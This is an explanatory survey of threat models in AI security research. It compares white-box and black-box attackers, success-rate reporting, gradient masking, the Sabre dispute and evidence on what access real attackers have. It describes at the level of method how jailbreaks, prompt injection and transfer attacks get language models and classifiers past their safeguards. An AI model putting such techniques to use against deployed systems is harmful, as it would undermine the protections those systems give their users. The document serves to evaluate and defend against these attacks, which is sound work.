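# Reporting the Weakest Attacker: Black-Box and White-Box Threat Models in AI Security Research

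## White-box and black-box attackers, and the rule of reporting the weaker one

Security researchers attack AI systems to learn how they fail before someone hostile does. Some attacks make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Others target language models. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. The outcome of all these attacks depends heavily on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at outputs. Papers often test an attack under both conditions, or something close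 to them, so anyone who wants to sum up the paper in one number has to choose which result to report.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), for example, reports that its jailbreak attack, RAILS, succeeded on 90.2% of targets when run directly on Llama2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). An older gradient-based method succeeded on 43.9%. The researchers then prepared RAILS on a group of open-weight models and tried the results on commercial models that they could not inspect. The attack succeeded 82.9% of the time on GPT-3.5, 51.2% on Gemini Pro and 12.2% on GPT-4. The GPT-4 rate rose to 22.0% when they widened the group of models used in preparation.

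Both 90 per cent and 22 per cent are honest reports of that paper's results. For judging risk to the public, the commercial results are probably more relevant, since a stranger attacking a commercial chatbot does not have a copy of the model. But the gap between the figures does not reflect only the loss of access, because Llama2 and GPT-4 are different targets and one may be harder to attack than the other. RAILS also uses no gradients, so even its direct run is not strictly a white-box attack.

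### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) breaks it into goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The goal might be to cause a wrong classification, steal a copy of the model, or find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Knowledge covers the training data, the features the model uses and the algorithm. Capabilities are the actions available to the attacker. Some attackers can only send inputs and read outputs, while others can tamper with the training data. Strategy is how the attacker uses knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal. For example, someone who knows a neural network completely can follow its gradient, and someone who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor.

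A good threat model can be very short. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives its attacker only the text that the model returns, with no access to weights, internal state, or log-probabilities (the scores a model assigns to its possible next words). That is enough to specify the attacker's knowledge and capabilities, but strategy is harder to keep fixed. The study used one language model to drive the attacks on Fable 5 and, some months later, a newer one for Fable 5.1, because the first was no longer the strongest available. It therefore warns that it compares two pairs of target and attacker, not just two targets, even though the attacker's access never changed.

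A grey-box attacker has some internal knowledge of the system but not all. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it faces. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies adaptive attacks as white-box because knowing the defence is part of knowing the system. However, an attacker can know the defence without seeing the model's parameters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests published defences with adaptive attacks, covers attackers who see the parameters, only the output scores, or only the finished text.

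### Success rates and budgets

The attack success rate is the share of attempted targets on which an attack achieves its stated goal, under a stated budget and judge. For language models, the judge is usually another model that decides whether an answer counts as a success, and the rate can depend heavily on the threshold for success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports an attack on models that read images, scored by how closely the model's answer matches what the attacker wanted. With the paper's default threshold, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-5 and 70.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the strictest threshold, the same attack succeeded 28.0% and 7.0% of the time.

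The attack success rate also depends on which event counts as the goal. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on agents, meaning language models that use tools and act over many steps. It cites a benchmark of web agents in which an injected instruction diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases, while the attacker achieved the full aim in 16.7%. A summary could report either figure as "the attack success rate".

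The budget is the set of limits on what the attacker may do. For attacks on images, one limit is how much the image may be altered. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested six commercial models at three such limits, the largest twice the smallest, without access to the models' internals. Average success rose from 47.7% to 67.3% to 81.4% as the limit increased. The other common limit is the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send to the target.

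Query counts can mislead as a measure of how much effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a 2021 competition in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, which used 320, was two scientists who needed until the last day of the 42-day contest. The team that used 608 was one person, who finished on day 12. An attack that uses few queries may still take a lot of skilled labour, which the usual tables don't report.

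### The levels of access

An attacker with the highest level of access has the model's full parameters. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this level of access to openly released models, insiders and leaks.

The next weaker attacker sends inputs and sees the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs. Earlier work on image classifiers ordinarily called this attacker "black-box" and let it submit any picture, as often as desired, and see a probability for every class. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) argued that real services were more restrictive, and they defined three narrower settings, each with a product as its example.

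In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes. Google's Cloud Vision service worked roughly like this, returning "confidence scores" that did not add up to one, for a number of labels that varied from picture to picture. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees no scores, as with a photo app that tags pictures without showing a confidence level. Similarly, an attacker on a language model may see only the finished text. In the query-limited setting, the attacker still sees scores but can send only a limited number of inputs, because of time or money. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-screening service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, which would put a million-query attack at about $2,400.

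They then attacked one standard image classifier in all three settings. The task was demanding because the classifier had to assign the altered picture a particular wrong label, chosen at random.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial information | Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
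| Label only | Top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

The success rates barely change when the attacker sees only the label instead of full probabilities, but the number of queries rises more than two-hundredfold. At the price quoted above, the median attack would cost about $22 with full probabilities and nearly $6,500 with the label alone. Someone who looked only at the success rates would wrongly conclude that hiding the scores achieves almost nothing. The label-only row is based on 100 pictures, while the others are based on 1,000.

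The attacker with the least access cannot query the target at all before the real attempt. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of malware that must get past a victim's detector that its writer cannot query. This attacker has to rely on a transfer attack, preparing the input on one model, the surrogate, and using it on another. The results for GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 at the start of this section come from transfer attacks. Ilyas and colleagues noted that an earlier transfer attack on a commercial classifier had worked for 18% of its inputs. They reached rates above 90% by querying, though on a different classifier. Some transfer attacks now do better, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* reports an average of 77.1% across ten commercial models. But *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), which tries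 to jailbreak closed language models, reaches 46.67% on GPT-4.1 and only 18.67% on GPT-5. Its results show a dash instead of a number for methods that need white-box access, because nobody outside the company can run them on those models.

Black-box attackers can be hard to rank because a query limit can apply at any level of feedback. An attacker with a hundred queries and full probabilities is not obviously weaker or stronger than one with a million queries and only labels. Suya and colleagues therefore use separate scales for whether the attacker can query interactively, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. More feedback often helps. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), which tested eleven black-box attacks on eight models that read ballots, the attack that needed the most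 information did the most damage on five of the eight. But in published results, attacks with more access do not always do better. Suya and colleagues built the best attack yet for attackers who see the top few scores, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use only labels, a setting on which researchers had spent far more effort.

### What the labels hide

A reader who sees only "white-box" or "black-box" in an abstract cannot tell exactly what the attacker knows. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and compared the definitions. Co and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data. Shan and colleagues also use "white box", but for an attacker who does not have the training data. Hui and colleagues describe almost the same attacker as Shan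 and colleagues, one who knows nearly everything except the training data, but call the setting grey-box.

The meaning of "black-box" varies at least as much. Co and colleagues' black-box attacker knows nothing about the target and has no substitute data to practise on. In an earlier paper led by Suya, the black-box attacker has local models already trained for the same task as the target, which is a considerable advantage.

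Newer work on language models has added variants of these terms. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a study of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, uses "white-box" for an attacker who runs the model locally and controls its settings and how it picks words, but cannot change its weights. Its black-box attacker controls the whole raw input, including formatting that the ordinary web interface would add automatically. This attacker is therefore stronger than someone typing into that interface, whom the study puts in a separate category. *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks on models that take images and text, mainly uses "white-box" for tests on the same models used to prepare its attacks.

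Transfer attacks are confusing to classify because the attacker has full access to a surrogate model while preparing the attack but no such access to the target when using it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sensibly excludes white-box techniques from its threat model but admits the inputs they produce on a surrogate, since anyone can send those inputs to a closed model. For these attacks, "white-box" describes how the input was produced, not the attacker's access to the target.

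The terms "white-box" and "black-box" also leave unclear which parts of a system the attacker knows. Attackers face a whole product, with filters, rate limits and other software around the model, and someone who knows the model perfectly may know nothing about the rest. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping both terms and having papers state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, along with the exact form of output the attacker receives. This advice is sound but has had little visible effect on papers from 2025 and 2026.

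### The weakest-attacker rule

Summaries of studies that report several attackers often quote the result for the attacker with the least access. This practice can be called the "weakest-attacker rule". Under this rule, a summary of the RAILS study would report the transfer results rather than the 90.2% on Llama2.

One of two reasons people give for reporting the weaker attacker is that weaker attackers are more common. NIST calls black-box attacks "the most practical" because they need no knowledge of the system and use interfaces already open to ordinary users. Suya and colleagues likewise call black-box settings the more practical threat where a deployed system does not reveal its model. The ease of these attacks is a reason to expect many black-box attackers, but it doesn't establish how many there are or how real attackers behave, which are empirical questions.

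The other reason is that an attack that needs less access is a stronger finding. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the growing number of papers with restricted attackers to the principle that success in "constrained (and thus more realistic)" conditions is more impactful. This is partly a matter of logic. Anyone who holds the parameters can also do what an outsider does, so an attack that succeeds with little access also works for attackers with more, even if weak attackers are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues also caution that an attacker with almost no access who needs a very sophisticated strategy may be less realistic than the restriction suggests, if a cruder method would get the same result.

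The rule also does not settle which of the three commercial models in the RAILS study to quote, or whether an attacker with no queries but a good surrogate is weaker than one with a thousand queries and no surrogate. It is harder to apply to agents, because access to the model is only one of the things an attacker may have. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes a user who can only submit prompts from an attacker who can plant documents in the model's reference collection or control a web page it reads. Both could be "black-box" with respect to the model.

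No survey, benchmark or guideline appears to make this rule a standard. The *Lifecycle* survey says every evaluation should state the attacker's knowledge and access, and whether the attack needs many queries or gradients, because comparisons are misleading otherwise. It does not say which attacker's result should lead. Shahriar and colleagues recommend three additions to standard reporting, none of which concerns the choice between attackers: a clear definition of each rate, a measure of how useful the system remains under attack, and the tokens and time used. NIST's section on attacker knowledge gives white-box tests a separate purpose, which is to expose a system to the worst case and to evaluate defences.

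The habit of reporting the weaker attacker is not universal. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that work with tables of data, calls the white-box attack "the most severe threat scenario" because full access lets the attacker compute exact gradients. Someone who wanted to show the worst that could happen to such a model would cite the white-box result.

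## What a result against one attacker shows about another

One reason to report the weaker attacker is that its successes carry over to attackers with more access. This argument holds only under certain conditions, and readers can easily infer too much from it.

Take one target, one goal, one judge and one budget. A black-box attacker can choose any strategy that uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker can choose any of those strategies too, by running the model, reading the output and ignoring the parameters. The white-box attacker also has further strategies, such as following gradients. Write R(black) for the success rate of the best strategy open to the black-box attacker, and R(white) for the best one open to the white-box attacker. The best option in a larger set can't be worse than the best option in a smaller set inside it, so:

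R(white) ≥ R(black)

The same reasoning applies to any two levels of access. An attacker who sees the probability of every label can ignore all but the top label, so the best attack that uses probabilities is at least as good as the best attack that uses only the top label.

The inequality depends on what the attackers can do, not on what a paper calls them. Someone who has a model's parameters but no account with the company that runs it cannot test inputs against the company's filters, while an ordinary customer can. Neither attacker can do everything the other can, so the inequality does not apply. It also does not apply across different targets, such as Llama2 and GPT-4 in the RAILS study.

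### Measured rates are lower bounds

Researchers can't measure R directly. They run particular attacks, and the rate they measure, m, belongs to one strategy or to the best of a few. The best possible strategy does at least as well. Computing R exactly is generally out of reach. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, point out that for the usual limits on altering a picture, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. What experiments give is therefore:

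m(black) ≤ R(black) ≤ R(white), and m(white) ≤ R(white)

Here m(white) need not be higher than m(black), so Suya and colleagues could find that attacks using only labels beat attacks that also use the top few scores. The best possible attack with scores must be at least as good as any attack using only labels, but nobody had found it yet.

The gap between m and R can be large. Djilani and colleagues ran black-box attacks on image classifiers trained to resist attack. In the first version of the study, from December 2024, the best attack on one of these classifiers, a ResNet50, succeeded on 3.56% of pictures. The later version added two attacks that rely only on querying the target, and one of them succeeded on 16.05% of pictures against the same classifier, with the same limit on altering the pictures. The first figure therefore understated the risk from black-box attackers by a factor of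 more than four, and 16.05% is also only a lower bound.

White-box measurements have the same problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, name badly tuned attacks as a frequent reason why defences look stronger than they are. They ran two versions of one white-box attack on a series of published defences, one that accepted any wrong label and one that aimed at specific wrong labels. On each of the ten best-ranked defences, the version with specific labels left between 1.1 and 5.8 percentage points fewer pictures correctly classified, even though accepting any wrong label should be the easier task.

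### What carries over and what does not

If a black-box attack succeeds on 40% of targets, R(black) is at least 40%, and so is R(white) at the same budget. If someone proves that no white-box attack can succeed on more than 10% of targets, R(white) is at most 10%, and so is R(black). The same reasoning applies to any two attackers when one has all of the other's access and more.

Neither inference works in reverse. If a white-box attack succeeds 90% of the time, R(black) could still be anywhere between zero and 100%. A model that is safe against black-box attackers may not be safe against white-box attackers. For example, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence against attackers who query a model and see its scores, and reports lower success rates for the four attacks tested. Even a perfect defence of this kind might do nothing against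 someone who has the model's parameters. A proof that no attacker who sees scores can succeed would at least cover attackers who see only labels, but a test of four attacks doesn't, because a label-only attack might succeed where those four failed.

Proofs of robustness are rare and narrow. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that a proof typically covers a specific set of examples and a stated limit on changing them, with no guarantee for other examples. At the time, proofs for large image classifiers covered only small changes, and the best unproven defences often appeared orders of magnitude stronger. Carlini and colleagues also write that a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. This is correct if the evaluation comes close to R(white), but an evaluation that used a poor white-box attack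 implies very little about robustness to any attacker.

When a summary quotes a high black-box success rate, readers learn something about every attacker with more access, but a low rate shows only that the attacks tried did not do well.

### When the budgets differ

The inequality assumes that both attackers have the same budget. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on standard image tests generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, while a black-box attack may need more than 100,000 queries. If a paper compares a white-box attack of 100 steps with a black-box attack of 100,000 queries, the black-box attack could do better without contradicting the inequality, because the white-box attacker's budget was too small to run the same attack.

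Such a result would reflect the comparison more than the abilities of real white-box attackers. Someone who has the model can run it as often as their computers allow. Carlini and colleagues note that few reasonable threat models let an attacker compute 100 steps but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate still rises.

How much an attacker may change the input matters at least as much. In *RobustBlack*, the TREMBA attack succeeded on 3.56% of images when it could change each pixel by at most 4 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, 9.52% when the limit was 8, and 32.67% when it was 16. A comparison that gave the black-box attacker the largest limit and the white-box attacker the smallest could easily rank the wrong one as stronger.

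### A defence that seems to stop the stronger attacker

Suppose researchers test a new defence on 1,000 pictures and give the white-box and black-box attackers the same budget. Their white-box attack succeeds on 20 pictures (2%) and their black-box attack on 400 (40%). If they reported only the white-box result, the defence would seem to hold against the strongest attacker 98% of the time. But a white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack, and so could succeed on at least 40% of the pictures. The 2% figure is low because the white-box attack was a poor test of the defence.

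Under the weakest-attacker rule, a summary of this imaginary paper would quote 40%. That is the right number to quote, both because black-box attackers may be more common and because it is the better estimate of what a white-box attacker could do.

Counting a picture as lost if any attack succeeds on it can raise the estimate further. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method. If the black-box attack's 400 successes include all 20 of the white-box attack's, the total stays at 400. If they include none of them, the total is 420 and R(white) is at least 42%.

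Comparing the attacks picture by picture can also reveal a problem that the averages hide. Suppose the white-box attack succeeds on 450 pictures and the black-box attack on 300. These totals are in the expected order, but if 80 of the 300 are not among the 450, the white-box attack missed 80 pictures it should have been able to attack successfully, and at least 530 are vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues say there should be very few such cases.

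If the original figures were swapped, with 40% for the white-box attack and 2% for the black-box attack, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether limited access holds black-box attackers to about 2% or the black-box attack is weak.

### Defences that make gradients useless

When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, researchers usually suspect gradient masking. Most white-box attacks change the input step by step, following the model's gradient. A defence can make the gradient missing, random or wrong without fixing the model's mistakes, so these attacks fail even though inputs that would fool the model still exist. An attacker who ignores gradients and just tries inputs may be unaffected.

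In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design guarantees this effect. Some include an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others change the input or the network at random on each run, so a gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. Others run the input through a network many times, which makes the gradient grow or shrink until it is useless.

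Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a proof. Seven relied on useless gradients. They found a way to get a usable gradient back for each kind of failure, and they attacked every defence within the limits set by its own paper. They report that they got past six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the seven were left with 0% accuracy under attack, and the others with 5%, 9% and 55%. Some of the papers had combined their defence with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with the correct labels, but these figures are for the new defences alone. The two defences that did not rely on useless gradients were both forms of adversarial training. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy, the latter under a tighter limit on altering the pictures.

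The original tests had not broken any rule about access. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

A white-box attack may be flawed if a black-box attack outperforms it, or if it still fails when the attacker may change the input without limit. An attacker with no limit could replace the picture with a different one, so the success rate should reach 100%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on models that read ballots, reports an example of the second. On one network, a standard white-box attack with no effective limit still left the model correct on 16% of pictures. The researchers concluded that the gradients were misleading and worked on improving their attack instead of crediting the model with 16% robustness.

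Some researchers now run black-box attacks alongside white-box attacks for this reason. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that gradient-free attacks on its malware detector succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, about as often as gradient-based attacks or less. The paper describes this as a sign of "genuine robustness". This is some evidence of robustness, but two of the black-box attacks were capped at 3,000 and 5,000 queries, far below the 100,000 that Carlini and colleagues consider unremarkable for images. Black-box attacks this limited may not reveal whether the white-box attacks were weak too.

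### The Sabre dispute

In 2024 researchers disagreed over whether a white-box evaluation has to include any black-box attacks. Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters an input before a classifier sees it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it for 2024. According to Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Diallo and Patras claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on a standard image test from 29% to 11%.

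Some of the results could not have been right. The classifier kept about 93% accuracy when the attacker could shift every pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey. On a set of speech recordings, its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under one.

Carlini also objected that the paper included no attacks that work without gradients or that use only labels. Diallo and Patras replied that these were "not in the context of our threat model", which considered only "gradient-based (whitebox) attacks". Carlini answered that a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and use only the loss, from which the gradient is computed.

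Carlini is right about this, for the same reason that R(white) ≥ R(black). A threat model can describe the strategy an attacker is expected to use, but a defence that holds only against that strategy offers little protection. Carlini and colleagues had already written in 2019 that a threat model must not constrain the attacker's approach. Diallo and Patras could have claimed only that Sabre resists the attacks they ran, and Carlini says they told him privately that they had intended this. But that claim is much weaker than robustness to white-box attackers, and he found no such restriction in the paper.

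When Carlini changed one line of Sabre's published code, the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both image tests. He reports that Diallo and Patras accepted this result and released a second version with a step that the paper had not described. On a colour-image test, his attack on that version succeeded every time, using a model he had trained himself. On handwritten digits it succeeded only 21% of the time, still higher than the 13% that earlier work had reported against simple pixel rounding. A third version appeared to keep 90% accuracy on the colour images until he changed one line of the attack, which brought it to 0%. The fourth version's accuracy fell to 4%. This is Carlini's account, and he writes that the Sabre team would not check the inputs from his last attack.

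All four of Carlini's attacks used gradients that he had corrected. A strong black-box attack could have revealed the problem earlier. But Diallo and Patras list AutoAttack among their tests, and AutoAttack normally includes an attack that needs no gradients. It is unclear from the published exchange whether they ran that part or, if they did, why it didn't expose the problem.

### Why AutoAttack uses both kinds of attack

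AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that queries the model and reads its scores. All settings are fixed, so researchers do not have to tune the attacks for each new defence and cannot weaken them by tuning them badly.

Croce and Hein chose four different attacks because most papers relied on a single gradient method or weaker versions of it. If a defence makes the gradient unreliable, similar methods are likely to fail together. Adding a black-box attack to a white-box test is legitimate, since a white-box attacker could run it, and it may help researchers notice when the gradients are misleading.

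AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so it cannot exploit the weaknesses of a particular one. Carlini notes that AutoAttack's creators see it as a complement to attacks designed for the specific defence. In the original Sabre paper, AutoAttack did no better against the defence than a simpler gradient attack.

### Black-box attacks on models built to resist white-box attacks

If safety against white-box attackers carries over to weaker attackers, models that resist AutoAttack should also resist black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested this on nine image classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by their results against AutoAttack. They ran fourteen black-box attacks on 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten were transfer attacks, two used only queries to the target, and two combined queries with surrogates. An attack could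 change each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255, and it succeeded if the classifier's label changed.

Before the main test, they compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of pictures against the ordinary model and 3.56% against the adversarially trained one. BASES, the other attack that combines queries with surrogates, fell from 81.08% to 2.83%. Quadrupling both attacks' computing budgets made little difference, with TREMBA reaching 5.24% on the adversarially trained model and BASES 2.56%.

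The table gives success rates for five of the nine robust models. The two attacks that query the target could make up to 1,000 queries per picture.

| Robust model | AutoAttack (full access) | Square (scores) | SignFlip (labels only) | Best transfer attack (no queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 2.27% |
| ResNet50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet50 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 2.78% |
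| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.07% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.14% |

In every row, success falls as the attacker's access shrinks. This is partly because AutoAttack includes Square, so it can hardly do worse than Square alone at a similar budget. Comparing models is more informative. AutoAttack succeeds about half as often on the two strongest models as on ResNet18, and the black-box attacks' success rates fall by at least as much.

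An earlier study, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), had less encouraging results. It tested nine defences against black-box attackers who adapted to each defence. On each of two image datasets, seven of the nine improved accuracy under attack by less than 25%. The choice of defences may explain much of the difference. Djilani and colleagues only included models that had already done well against AutoAttack, while the 2020 study took recent defences more broadly. Real white-box robustness is useful against black-box attackers, but much of the robustness claimed in papers from that period was not real.

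Even among models that do well against AutoAttack, the white-box ranking does not determine the black-box ranking. The inequality caps R(black) for each model separately, and two models with similar caps can have different values of R(black). AutoAttack had its lowest success rate, 25.48%, on a defence that combines a robust model with an ordinary one. Yet one transfer attack succeeded on 2.48% of pictures against this combination and 0.64% against Swin-L. That attack also succeeded less often against the much simpler ResNet models in the table than against the combination. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model in the combination explains this, since the attackers had prepared their inputs on ordinary models.

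The black-box rates in the table also depend on the surrogate, the model an attacker practises on. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES a robust surrogate as well, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square's 8.65%. This surrogate, Swin-B, was a smaller model that Swin-L's developers had built with the same defence, so the attack had more help than most outsiders would have. But robust surrogates lowered success rates against the ordinary ResNet50 by about 35 percentage points on average. An attacker who cannot tell how robust the target is may therefore pick the wrong surrogate and get a success rate well below what black-box access allows. The study covers only image classifiers, and Djilani and colleagues say they did not test large models such as GPT.

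## What is known about the access real attackers have

People also report the weaker attacker because they believe that most real attackers can't see inside the systems they target. The evidence for this is limited to a survey of practitioners, a few case studies and some searches for recorded incidents.

### Opportunity and cost

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made an early call for realistic attackers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games", in which the attacker receives a picture and may alter it only slightly. They asked researchers who claim a security motive to describe at least one plausible attacker who would face the rules in their paper. One of their examples is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted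 video. The viewers don't mind if the picture looks a little different, so the streamer has no reason to keep the changes small. Gilmer and colleagues note that people already make large, obvious changes to video to get past this kind of software.

They mainly criticize the limit on changes to the input, but they also list the attacker's knowledge among the rules a paper has to state. They add that if an attacker can reach the same goal without causing the model to make a mistake, the research may be missing something important about that system's security.

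Later work applies similar reasoning to access. Companies seldom give outsiders their models' parameters, and an attacker who could get them would often have an easier way to do the same damage. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris first released in 2023, gives the example of a hospital. Someone with enough access to alter a scan unnoticed, in exactly the way that changes the diagnosis, could more easily change the patient's record.

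In a 2022 online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that for malware, calculating an input to fool a model takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. Battista Biggio, a researcher known for work on such attacks, replied that exposing a model's weaknesses was still useful, since the point of a defence is to make attacks harder.

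These arguments are plausible, but they are about what attackers could do and what would make sense for them, not what attackers have been observed doing.

### What outsiders can reach

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They asked which parts of each respondent's system an outsider could reach, including the training data, the model, and its inputs and outputs. They then counted how many systems met the requirements of each standard attack.

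For evasion (altering an input so that the model gets it wrong), a white-box attacker needs access to the model and its inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents, about 11 people, gave outsiders both. When Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement for model access, the share rose to 34.6%. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but not access the model or training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could send inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on guesswork or a transfer attack.

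The survey is good evidence that outsiders have black-box access to far more systems than they have white-box access to, but weaker evidence about the kind of black-box attacker that papers assume. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that respondents said outsiders could send with the number that published attacks needed.

| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
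|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Companies that allow queries mostly allow either very few or an unlimited number, while most papers assume a number in between. Grosse and colleagues therefore recommend research on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

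The mismatch matters less than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. About 24% of respondents allow more than 1,000. Reducing the number of queries an attack needs from 1,000 to 100 would add only the 4.8% of respondents in the row above. Reducing it well below 100 could add up to 15.5 percentage points more. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which needed a median of 2.7 million queries, would be feasible mainly on the 15.6% of systems with no limit.

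Only 201 of the 271 respondents completed the survey, and 68 (25.1%) left at least one of the four main access questions blank. The percentages are out of all 271 respondents, including those who didn't answer. Leaving out all 68 would raise the white-box share to about 5.5% and the black-box share to about 46%, without changing the ratio between them. The ratio would change only if the people who skipped these questions ran very different systems from the people who answered.

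The survey has other limits. The respondents spoke English and worked mostly for companies based in Europe or North America. They reported on their own systems, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher, since practitioners can only describe the routes they know about. The headline figures also leave out access by employees and clients, which the survey recorded separately. Each respondent counts once, so a tool with fifty users has the same weight as a product with millions. About a third of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 staff.

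Most importantly, the survey measured what access attackers could get, not how often they use it. Attackers don't choose systems at random, so the 4.1% of systems open to white-box attack could attract much more or much less than 4.1% of attackers.

### A spam filter, a phishing detector and a contest

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam. A post must pass four layers of checks. The first tries to detect automated activity, the second checks whether the account got its permission to post legitimately, and the third looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users. Only the last examines the content, using the sort of classifier that research papers attack.

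The first layer of Facebook's spam defenses blocks rapid, repeated automated queries, which many black-box attacks depend on. A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer stopped them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait before acting, and it may respond differently to the same post another time.

A typical black-box attacker in a paper sends thousands of inputs and gets a clear answer to each. A spammer on Facebook can't send that many and doesn't get clear answers. If filters like Facebook's are common, the standard black-box attacker is also stronger than many real ones, and a success rate at 1,000 queries may overstate what an outsider could do to the classifier. The case study describes the filter's design but not how often spammers get past it.

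The researchers also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which uses several image classifiers. An outsider could see its verdict only by subscribing to the company's product and waiting for the page to appear on a blocklist. The researchers took the detector's logs for July 2022 and kept the 40 websites that phishing pages most often imitated. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, so human analysts had to check them. Two of the researchers searched these pages for possible adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. They stopped after finding 100 candidates in about 4,600 pages.

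The 100 pages used simple visual tricks that require no knowledge of the model, some of which phishers have used for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers are unlikely to have used gradients, although they say they can't be certain. Their sample also excludes the most successful attacks, of whatever kind, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have confidently labeled a page that fooled it completely as safe, and the page would never have reached the researchers.

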